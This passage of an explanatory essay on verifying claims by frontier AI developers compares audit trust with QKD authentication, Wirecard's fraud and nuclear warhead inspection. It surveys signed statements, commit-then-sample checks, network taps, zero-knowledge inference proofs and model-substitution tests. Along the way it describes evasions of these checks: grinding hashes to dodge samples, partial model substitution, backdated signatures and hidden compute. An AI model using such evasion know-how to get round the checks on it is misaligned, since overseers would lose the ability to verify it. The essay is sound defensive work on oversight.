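3. The auditor checks that the address really belongs to the bank and sends the request without passing it through the company.
4. The bank replies directly to the auditor.
5. The auditor compares the reply with the company's books and investigates any difference.

The bank has its own records and usually no reason to help the company lie. But the procedure protects the auditor only if the third step is sound. If the company supplies the bank's address and the auditor doesn't check it, an accomplice can receive the request and confirm any balance. An unchecked address has the same weakness as a verification key that arrives with the report it is supposed to verify.

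Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its total assets. Its auditor, EY, approved the company's financial statements for years. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not confirmed the supposed balances directly with the Singapore bank OCBC. It had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who supposedly managed the money, the parties whose claims it was checking.

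Wirecard later claimed that the money was with two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. In June 2020 both banks said that the account documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find enough evidence for the €1.9 billion. A week later it filed for insolvency. The Philippine central bank said the money had apparently never entered the country's financial system.

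EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even a very thorough audit may not uncover this kind of collusion. That is a fair point about some of the later documents, which employees of the Philippine banks may have helped to produce. If a bank employee signs a false confirmation, an auditor who writes to the right address can still get a false answer. But collusion in the Philippines doesn't explain why EY failed for several years to ask the bank in Singapore, an independent source it could have used.

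Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and the US energy company Enron as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The two explanations are compatible, since an auditor who fears losing a client may hesitate to insist on a direct answer from the client's bank. AI auditors could face the same pressure, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and assessors depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

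AI auditors also have fewer outsiders to ask. A cloud provider could confirm how many processors a developer rented, much as a bank confirms a balance. The auditor could then compare that figure with the developer's list of training runs. But the provider usually can't confirm which model ran on those processors or how it scored. A developer that owns its data centres may be the only party with records of its computing.

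### What penalties for false statements add

An auditor may trust a developer's statement partly because lying would be costly. Illinois's frontier AI safety law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's published safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

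A penalty gives the developer a reason to be truthful, but it doesn't help the auditor recognise a lie. How well it deters lying also depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 10%, a $1 million fine costs the developer $100,000 on average. A company that would lose more than this by delaying a new model could still profit from a false statement, unless it also feared lawsuits, staff departures or damage to its reputation. Doubling the chance of detection raises the average cost as much as doubling the fine. Wirecard produced false accounts even though this was already illegal.

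The Illinois ban exempts statements made in good faith. If an employee honestly names the wrong model version, the developer owes no penalty, but the auditor still has a false statement. Liability therefore can't replace checks for ordinary mistakes. The accord has no penalties of its own, so an auditor working under it has even less reason to accept an unverified statement.

Signatures and penalties reinforce each other, since a developer cannot plausibly deny making a false statement that it signed. Illinois also requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If a former employee later reveals that the tested model was not the deployed one, investigators who obtain the report can establish what the developer told the auditor.

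## How far does the comparison with QKD hold?

The comparison holds for the first key, because neither Bob nor an auditor can get that key from the messages it is meant to check. It fails when a party may be dishonest, because QKD protects two honest parties against an outsider, whereas an auditor has to allow for a developer who signs false statements with a genuine key. The table lists this difference and some smaller ones. The comparison is an argument by analogy, not a finding from research on QKD or auditing.

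| | QKD | Audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first authentic key | outside the protocol | outside the signed reports |
| Who may cheat | Eve | an impostor, or the developer itself |
| What a valid tag or signature establishes | Alice sent this message | the developer made this statement |
| What earlier successes add | more secret key, with a stated chance of failure | a longer record, which says little about the next statement |
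| What the parties need | authentic messages and a secret result | authentic statements |
| Effect if the authentication key leaks later | none on earlier keys | backdated statements, unless something else proves the dates |

### The first key

One hundred valid signatures under a key that arrived by email show only that all the reports come from holders of that key, as with trust on first use. Similarly, further messages do not help Bob in QKD if he starts with nothing specific to Alice.

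Battarbee and colleagues explain that authentication methods detect changes to a message, while the sender's identity is implicit in the set-up. If the set-up ties the wrong key to Alice's name, every later check will work as designed but accept the wrong person's messages as hers. The same is true of both a chip manufacturer's root key and the developer's own key.

### Honest users and an outside attacker

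Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution*, list the assumptions behind a typical security proof:

- Quantum theory is correct and complete.
- Alice and Bob have an authenticated classical channel.
- The quantum channel has a known level of noise when Eve does not interfere. (This ensures only that the protocol finishes, not that the key is secret.)
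- Alice's and Bob's devices do what the protocol prescribes.
- No information leaves their laboratories except what they deliberately send over the two channels.

The last two assumptions exclude a dishonest Alice. If she emailed the finished key to Eve, Bob could not detect it by any measurement, and the proof would not apply. Assuming that Alice is honest is reasonable for QKD, because she wants the key to stay secret as much as Bob does. The survey *Using quantum key distribution for cryptographic purposes* cautions that the term "unconditional" security can mislead, since the proofs depend on several such assumptions.

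In an audit, the sender may gain from deceiving the recipient. A developer that wants to release a model benefits if the auditor believes the model is safe, whether or not it is. Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*, call tasks "mistrustful" when the two participants have competing interests and either may cheat. *Fully Distrustful Quantum Cryptography* (2011) contrasts such tasks with device-independent QKD, in which Alice and Bob test their equipment instead of trusting it. They can cooperate on these tests, whereas in a mistrustful task "honest parties can rely only on themselves".

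### Quantum physics offers less protection against a dishonest participant

The 1984 paper that introduced BB84 also contains a protocol for two people who distrust each other and want to toss a coin at a distance:

1. Alice picks one basis, rectilinear or diagonal, and sends Bob a series of photons with random bits, all in that basis.
2. Bob measures each photon in a random basis. His results do not reveal which basis Alice used, so he has to guess, and he wins if he is right.
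3. Alice tells him the basis and the bits.
4. Bob checks her bits against his results for the photons that he measured in that basis.

If Alice lies about the basis, she has to guess Bob's results, and her chance of matching 20 photons is about one in a million. But she can cheat by preparing entangled pairs and sending Bob one photon from each. After he guesses, she measures her own photons in the basis he didn't guess, learns exactly which bits to announce, and wins every time. Bozzio and colleagues note that the paper that introduced the protocol also described an attack on it.

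The coin toss fails because Alice can change her choice of basis after she has supposedly fixed it. *Why Quantum Bit Commitment And Ideal Quantum Coin Tossing Are Impossible* proves that a cheater with a quantum computer can defeat any quantum scheme meant to fix a hidden bit with information-theoretic security. Bozzio and colleagues explain that if what Bob holds looks the same for 0 and 1, Alice can turn one into the other by acting only on the part she kept. Even in the best possible scheme, a dishonest sender or receiver succeeds about 74% of the time, compared with 50% in an ideal scheme.

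A developer's published hash of its weights is also a commitment, but it depends on the computational assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash. Quantum physics cannot replace that assumption. QKD's physical guarantee therefore does not extend to an audit in which the developer may cheat.

### From an authentic statement to a true one

Suppose a developer signs the statement "the model refused 99% of dangerous requests". The auditor can reason as follows:

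1. The auditor holds the developer's real verification key.
2. The signature on the statement is valid under that key.
3. Only the developer can produce such signatures.
4. Therefore the developer made the statement.

All four lines hold even if the true figure is 90%. To conclude that the figure is 99%, the auditor needs one of two further premises:

- **An honest source.** The developer is truthful about this subject and has not made a mistake.
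- **An independent mechanism.** The figure came from something that the developer does not control and that reports such figures correctly.

A bank's direct reply to a financial auditor relies on the second premise. So does a report from a TEE, but the premise is doubtful if the developer owns the machine and can open it.

Maurer and Schmid also treat trust as a separate premise. In their calculus, an intermediary T can pass on an authentic message from A to B only if B trusts T to identify its sources properly and not to spread false information. B does not have to trust A, because the calculus establishes only who sent the message. An auditor who wants to know whether the message is true has to add a premise about A.

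Bob also depends on Alice's statements being true, but he can compare them with his own data. If a tenth of the positions that Alice describes as matching are really mismatches, Bob's bits there are random, and the error test shows about 5% extra errors. An auditor who receives only a signed score has no comparable data. However, an auditor can investigate the developer by interviewing staff, inspecting machines and repeating tests. Alice and Bob cannot investigate Eve in this way. Ferradini and colleagues point out that no experiment can directly confirm that a key is secret, because Alice and Bob have no access to what Eve knows.

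A true statement can still support a false conclusion. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways in which it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while a riskier version is in use elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the tested configuration no longer matches the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm in a system that lets it use tools over long periods.
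- The public service is secure, but the storage for the weights is not. A thief could run the stolen weights without any of the service's safeguards.

QKD has had the same kind of problem. Ferradini and colleagues give the example of proofs that were correct but assumed single photons, while experimenters used weak laser pulses that sometimes contained several. Eve could keep one photon from such a pulse, wait until Alice announced the basis, and then read the bit without causing an error.

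### Does trust accumulate?

Alice and Bob can use a short initial secret to produce far more key, but their confidence does not grow with the amount of key. Each session extends their initial trust to more key and adds a small probability of failure, which is at most a known limit, ε. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the probability that any of a million sessions fails is at most one in 10,000.

Authenticity carries over similarly in an audit, because the developer can sign each new key with the old one. Confidence in the truth of the statements does not carry over, because a valid signature on last month's report is no evidence that this month's report is true.

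Even a record of true statements helps less than one might expect. Suppose an auditor considers three types of developer possible, with the invented probabilities below. The auditor then investigates 20 routine reports and finds that all are true:

| Type of developer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 80% | 88% |
| Careless: one report in ten is false | 10% | 1% |
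| Strategic: lies only when the stakes are high | 10% | 11% |

A careless developer would have only about a 12% chance of getting all 20 reports right, so the record almost rules out carelessness. But a strategic developer would get all the routine reports right, just as an honest one would, so the record cannot help the auditor tell them apart. It even makes the strategic type slightly more likely, because the careless type is now so unlikely. The record would be more informative if the developer could not predict which reports the auditor would investigate, or if some of them had involved high stakes.

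Audit findings also go out of date, unlike a secret key stored in a safe. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

### Secrecy as well as authenticity

Alice and Bob need their result to be secret, and if they use authentication tags, they also need to share a secret beforehand. Digital signatures remove the need for that initial secret, which Maurer and Schmid consider a major achievement of public-key cryptography.

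The initial secret need not be perfect. Ferradini and colleagues mention authentication protocols that work with a weak secret, such as a password made from poor-quality randomness, or with copies of it that contain errors. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) also notes that a weak secret key is enough for information-theoretically secure authentication. Eve must still know too little about the secret to impersonate its holders.

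An auditor's first key does not have to be secret, so the developer can distribute many copies of it. Each extra copy makes it harder for an impostor to substitute a false key unnoticed, whereas copying a secret key makes it easier to steal. Auditors do not need secrecy to check a signature, though they may need it for other purposes, such as protecting test questions.

They do need to convince other people, which they could not do with tags. Bozzio and colleagues list four guarantees that a signature scheme should give:

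- Nobody but the signer can produce a valid signature.
- The signer cannot later deny having signed.
- Recipients accept every correctly made signature.
- A recipient who accepts a signature can expect other recipients to accept it too.

The second guarantee protects against a dishonest signer, so signatures suit audits better than tags do. An auditor who finds a false statement can show a regulator that the developer made it.

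### When a key leaks

If a tag key leaks after the session it authenticated, the secret key from that session is still safe, because Eve can no longer interfere. A leak of unused tag keys is more serious, since Eve can use them to impersonate Alice in the next session.

A developer's signing key remains sensitive for as long as anyone relies on its signatures, because a thief could use it to backdate reports. According to a standard handbook that Battarbee and colleagues quote, authenticating a message does not guarantee when it was created. Whoever holds the key can therefore put any date on a signed report. Such a theft is plausible, since Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

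A public log limits the damage from a stolen key, because a thief who gets the key in June cannot add an entry for March. Auditors can still rely on signatures logged before the theft, but they cannot distinguish other genuine signatures from forgeries.

A dishonest developer can backdate statements without any theft, because it holds the key. After an accident in June, it could sign a warning and date it March to suggest that it had told its customers in time. It could also try to disown an embarrassing statement from March by claiming that a thief had signed it. If the developer was supposed to log such warnings, the lack of a log entry from March exposes the first deception. A March entry for the embarrassing statement makes the second claim implausible if the reported theft happened in June. Neither problem has a counterpart in QKD, where Bob takes part in the session as it happens and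 Alice has no reason to mislead him about its date.

### Isn't this just the lesson of public-key infrastructure?

A web browser comes with the keys of certification authorities installed and uses them to check websites' certificates. This system is called public-key infrastructure, and an auditor could learn from it, without knowing about QKD, that a first key must come from outside. Battarbee and colleagues themselves conclude that the dependence on authentication "is not special to QKD".

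The objection is largely right. For practical advice on issuing, replacing and revoking keys, public-key infrastructure is the better model for audits. It also shows why long chains of certificates are risky. Maurer and Schmid compare such a chain to a company whose president hires trustworthy vice-presidents, who hire the next level of managers, and so on. The company will still end up with some untrustworthy employees. A company can survive this, but one dishonest authority can break a chain of certificates. If a regulator certifies audit firms, which certify developers' keys, the recipient of a report has to trust both the regulator and the firm.

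QKD separates assumptions about mathematics from assumptions about authentication more clearly than website certificates do. When an attack on a website's certificate succeeds, the cause may be a mathematical weakness or an authority that certified the wrong key. QKD with authentication tags does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard, yet Eve can still impersonate both parties if the authenticated channel is missing. Stronger mathematics therefore cannot remove the need for a first key. The theorem by Tupkary and colleagues lets researchers prove a protocol secure with ideal authentication and deal with realistic authentication afterwards. An auditor could similarly list the assumptions about the key, the signature, the source and the test separately, and explain which conclusion depends on each.

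QKD users can also quantify the remaining risk. Ferradini and colleagues note that computational schemes usually guarantee only that attacks become less likely to succeed as keys get longer, with no explicit limit on the chance of success. In QKD, users can choose ε as engineers choose an acceptable chance that a bridge will collapse. The cost of insuring against a failure is roughly ε times the loss. If a breach would cost $1 billion, and ε is 10⁻¹⁰ for each of a million sessions, insuring all the sessions would cost about $100,000. Alice and Bob can compare this with the cost of making ε smaller.

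The number limits the chance that Alice and Bob accept an insecure key. The chance that a key is insecure, given that they accepted it, can be much higher. If Eve measures every photon in every session, Alice and Bob will almost always abort, but she will probably know much of any key they do accept. Similarly, if an audit catches 99% of false reports and a developer submits only false ones, every report that passes is false.

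The number also takes the first key for granted. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the courier who delivered it worked for Eve. The total chance of failure over the million sessions is then at most

0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011,

and most of it comes from the courier. Making ε smaller would hardly help.

For an audit, the auditor also has to add the chance that a genuine statement is false. If the auditor puts this at 5%, it far outweighs the other risks, and stronger signatures would make almost no difference. The 5% is the auditor's estimate, whereas ε comes from a proof. The auditor can lower it only by learning more about the developer or by relying less on the developer's word.

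## Can checks be designed to need less trust in the developer?

An auditor can rely less on a developer's word if the developer has to commit to its records before someone else repeats a random sample of the computations. About 3,000 checks will probably expose a developer that falsifies one record in a thousand, if every computation is in the records. Making sure the records are complete requires equipment on the developer's premises, so the auditor has to trust the equipment and the people who installed it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they have to measure warheads at sites controlled by a host they distrust.

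### Commit first, then sample

Suppose a developer keeps a record of every computation, such as an answer to a customer or a step of training. Each record names the model, the input and the output. The check has four steps:

1. The developer hashes every record and publishes the hashes.
2. The auditor then picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer hands over the matching records, and the auditor confirms that they fit the hashes.
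4. Someone other than the developer repeats each computation and compares the result with the recorded output.

The published hashes are a commitment, so the developer can't correct a false record after learning which ones the auditor chose. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A useful rule is that 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks:

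| Share of false records | Chance that 3,000 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | 30,000 |
| one in a million | 0.3% | 3 million |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) relies on this to keep down the cost of overseeing very large data centres.

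Sampling can reveal widespread falsification but is likely to miss a single lie. If a developer has a billion records and falsifies only the result of one safety test, 3,000 random checks have a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. So the auditor should check every important safety test and sample only the routine records. A secret training run is easier to catch because it takes many steps. If it used 1% of the developer's computing and the developer disguised it as ordinary requests of similar size, 300 random checks would probably find part of it.

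The developer must not be able to predict or influence the sample. Some systems compute the sample from the published hashes, so that no auditor has to take part. A dishonest developer could then change an irrelevant detail in a record, recompute the hashes, and see whether the new sample misses the false records. With 3,000 checks and 0.1% false records, each attempt has a 5% chance of working, so the developer needs about 20 attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) selected samples this way for its main measurements and tested a public source of random numbers separately. An auditor who takes part can prevent the attack by choosing the sample after the developer publishes the hashes.

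Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. According to Cankaya, the developer has to record the type of hardware, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment while a model serves users.

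### Every computation has to be in the records

A sample cannot contain a computation that nobody recorded. The developer could leave a training run out of the records or run it on chips the auditor doesn't know about. It could also invent records to account for machine time it spent on something else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, warn that without an independent witness, a trainer could fabricate consistent commitments for "phantom computations".

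The auditor can compare the records with the capacity of the machines. One thousand processors provide 720,000 processor-hours in a 30-day month. If the records account for only 650,000, the developer has to show what happened in the other 70,000. The auditor needs an independent count of the processors and some evidence of how busy they were to make this comparison.

Detecting hidden data centres requires other methods. *Summary* (2026), a guide to verifying international agreements by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists tracking the location of AI chips among its three main goals. An auditor of a single company could compare the processors the company has bought with the machines it has declared.

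### A design for parties who distrust each other

Cankaya's paper, also published by MIRI, describes how to capture records without relying on the owner of the machines. It assumes the hardest case, an agreement between two rival states. The host, which owns the data centre, may break the agreement, and the inspector may try to steal the host's model weights and customer data. Neither has to trust the other's chips, whereas a trusted execution environment requires both to trust its manufacturer.

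The design first captures evidence:

1. Network taps copy all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside. Each tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light so that the host and the inspector receive and store the same hashes.
3. The host computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which shows whether the tap sent out anything else.
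4. The host keeps the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which request or file.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the taps in more detail. The inspector never receives the traffic itself, even in encrypted form. Later, the inspector can have any part of it examined in a sealed room inside the data centre:

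1. The inspector sends a random selection of hashes into the room over a one-way line.
2. The host supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Separate computers trusted by the host, the inspector and a third party each check the hashes and repeat the computation.
4. Each computer applies the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
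5. The verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

If the inspector's computer puts a secret in its output, or the host's computer approves a false record, the two computers' outputs won't match. Nothing then leaves the room, and the mismatch triggers an investigation.

An inspector may be able to build a simple computer that is hard to attack but not one fast enough to run a large model. In Cankaya's solution, the simple computer sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted computer but withholds the output that the host claims. Without access to the claimed output, the fast computer has to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the result with the host's claim.

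Both sides have to trust the optical parts, but these contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and either side can examine the joint under a microscope. Other parts let light through in only one direction.

The host may still worry that the inspector's tap hides information in the brightness or timing of its light. The host therefore passes the signal through its own converter, which turns the light into electricity and back, then sends it on at random times. The inspector may worry that the converter changes the hashes, so a splitter after the converter returns a copy of the signal to the tap, which compares the copy with what it sent.

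### What does this design still assume?

Cankaya's design needs no trust in the host's statements, but it depends on several other conditions:

- Guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and how the taps are wired.
- People inspect random samples of the optical parts.
- Each side has at least one computer that it can trust, and the different computers do not share the same weakness.
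- The servers cannot send much information around the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines.
- The host has no important computing elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computing resources outside the scope of their work on taps.
- Someone has installed the whole system correctly.

Cankaya treats the last condition, a secure setup, as out of scope and lists the installation and power supply of the taps as open questions. The setup matters as much as the first key does in QKD. If an installer connects a tap to the wrong cable, the tap will produce correct hashes of harmless traffic for years, and every check of those hashes will pass.

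The two sides also need a procedure for handling mismatches. If an innocent fault spoils one repeated computation in 10,000, a round of 3,000 checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every fault as cheating, but accepting every excuse would deter nobody. Cankaya proposes measuring typical faults beforehand and agreeing on stages of further investigation.

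Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft for others to criticise. Some parts are already sold commercially, such as the 60 devices that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used to tap and record its network traffic. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

A commercial audit could use a simpler version, because contracts and professional secrecy give a developer some protection against its auditor that a state does not have against a rival. The audit could keep the taps and the random sampling but leave out the third party's computer and some defences against leaks. The auditor would still need people on site during installation.

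### How the six-layer framework compares

Cankaya's design focuses on network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes six largely independent ways to detect a violation. It considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
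|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they ran | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | The traffic does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use does not match the declared work | Analysis needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
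| Interviews | Employees contradict each other | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence services | Agents or intercepted messages reveal it | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several partial layers can also be useful together. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they were independent, all six would miss it in only one case in 64. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a host that employs only a few loyal people on a secret project weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

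The framework also separates two tasks that people can easily confuse when they rely on sampling: checking that declared computing is what the host says it is, and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Random re-execution helps only with the first. Whistleblowers and intelligence services can help with both, even when a data centre is missing from every list.

Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around the chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The measures that involve people could start much sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, considers verification in data centres possible within a few years of serious effort, given special monitoring hardware and one data centre that both sides have verified. For an AI audit today, a protected channel for whistleblowers is probably the easiest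 of the six layers to add.

### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of re-execution

A zero-knowledge proof convinces its recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given commitment produced a given answer, without copying the weights to anyone else's computer. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with such proofs if they become practical.

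They are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and AB = C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The auditor picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 3), and multiplies it by B and then by A, which gives (85, 193). Multiplying r by C gives the same pair. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the second result would have been (85, 196). For tables with n rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps but this check only about n². Modern proof systems extend the idea to a whole model and use commitments, so the recipient doesn't need to see the tables.

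In 2024, the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead, and Solberg supplies most of the other details for the comparison:

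| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Work compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof covers | the whole answer | one token by default |
| Hides the weights? | no | yes |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | about 19 MB per request |

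Proving every answer would still multiply a developer's computing costs, but proving a random sample is affordable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 3,000 proofs would cost about $192 and take one GPU a little over three days. But each Sable proof leaks some information, and after about 19,000 proofs the leaks are enough to reveal the weights. A developer that supplied 3,000 proofs a day would reach that number within a week, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. A developer with secret weights would need a system like FlashProve.

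Sable also works only with whole numbers, to avoid the rounding problem. Its version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proof therefore covers the whole-number version, and the developer has to offer that version to the public as well. For two newer models, the conversion lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the loss may be acceptable.

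Methods that need less computation also prove less. *Seal, Then Sample* applies proofs to randomly chosen layers of a model and reached 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run. If the developer had altered one of 80 layers, a proof covering 8 of them would have a 10% chance of catching the change, and 29 such proofs would have a 95% chance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and opens only a few random paths through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a full proof with the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the faster method assumes that different models produce recognisably different intermediate values.

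### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training involves a long series of changes to the weights. An auditor can't check the training just by repeating it, either, because two runs with identical code and data can produce different weights (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*).

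*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves a limited kind of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In its smaller setting, each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days. Proving full training this way is infeasible. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that proving full training would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by sampling. The developer commits to the training data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training it also commits to intermediate results, while taps record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks training steps at random, and the developer proves only those. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the preparations would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, mainly because the calculations must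 be exactly repeatable. This estimate excludes the cost of the proofs.

This is a plan with 13 open problems, and its June 2026 estimate for building a working prototype was about 36 months. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token, both common among today's leading models.

An auditor who cares more about the result of training than about its history can use an easier check. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations covered by the prototype took 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. The developer sees the questions during the test, so the auditor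 should not reuse them for a later model.

None of these proofs identifies the developer, so the auditor still needs an authentic copy of the developer's commitment.

### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

An auditor can also look for a substituted model without special equipment, by comparing the models' answers. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model was substituted. The auditor has to compare how often each model gives certain answers.

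Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. With 100 answers from each model, the expected difference is 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is 4.7 times, which is convincing. In practice, auditors would combine many questions, so they would need far fewer answers to each.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per question, it detected various changes to a model with a median probability of 77%. They also tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference can have an innocent cause, such as compressed weights or other settings, so it justifies asking the provider for an explanation but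 not yet accusing it of wrongdoing.

A provider can make detection much harder by using a substitute model for only some of its answers. If it does this for 10% of them, the 10-point difference in the example shrinks to one point, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues examined this and other evasions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and concluded that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution.

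Checks work better when the provider cooperates more. If the provider reveals the random numbers used to choose each word, an auditor with the model's real weights can predict almost every word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect, almost perfectly and within 300 tokens, a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. An auditor without the real weights would need a trusted party who has them.

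For a secret model, the auditor can use the answers collected during the audit as the reference, as in an AAL-2 audit. The auditor should compare them with answers obtained through ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the developer could recognise the auditor and again connect the auditor to the audited model.

### How nuclear inspectors trust equipment on the host's site

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads face a host country that has a motive to cheat and secrets to protect. The host could present a fake and keep the real warhead. The inspectors could detect a fake by measuring the object's radiation in detail, but if the warhead were real, the measurements would reveal its design.

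A common solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and displays only a green or red light. Cankaya mentions two American examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses the measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, while TRIS uses custom hardware for a single comparison. The sealed room in Cankaya's design follows the same principle.

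The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that its light shows the true result. The inspectors can choose a device at random from identical copies and examine the others. They can't take home the one they used, because it may still contain secret measurements. If the host supplies ten devices, for example, the inspectors can pick one to use and take the other nine to their laboratory before any measurement. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of using it. If it has rigged two or more, at least one goes to the laboratory. The inspectors then need seals and constant observation to prevent the host from exchanging or altering the chosen device. They can also test it on a radiation source they brought themselves.

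This works only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged device, which is difficult with modern chips. Cankaya cites research in which a small change in the chemical treatment of the silicon created a flaw that was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its manufacturer had no reason to rig it to cheat at warhead inspections decades later, and its structures are large enough to examine.

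### Comparing warheads without measuring their secrets

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. The inspectors compare the warhead with a reference warhead that they believe to be real. A source sends neutrons through each object to detectors behind it that need no electronics. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

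Before the measurement, the host secretly puts some bubbles in each detector. The following numbers are for illustration:

1. Without any object in the way, a detector would collect 5,000 bubbles.
2. At one position, the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 1,500 bubbles, so the host prepares that detector with 3,500.
3. If the inspected warhead is identical, it adds 1,500 and the total is 5,000. The other detectors also show 5,000, so the inspectors see a uniform picture that reveals nothing about the design.
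4. If the object is a fake that lets through enough for 2,000 bubbles, the total is 5,500. Random variation is only about 71 bubbles, so the inspectors notice.

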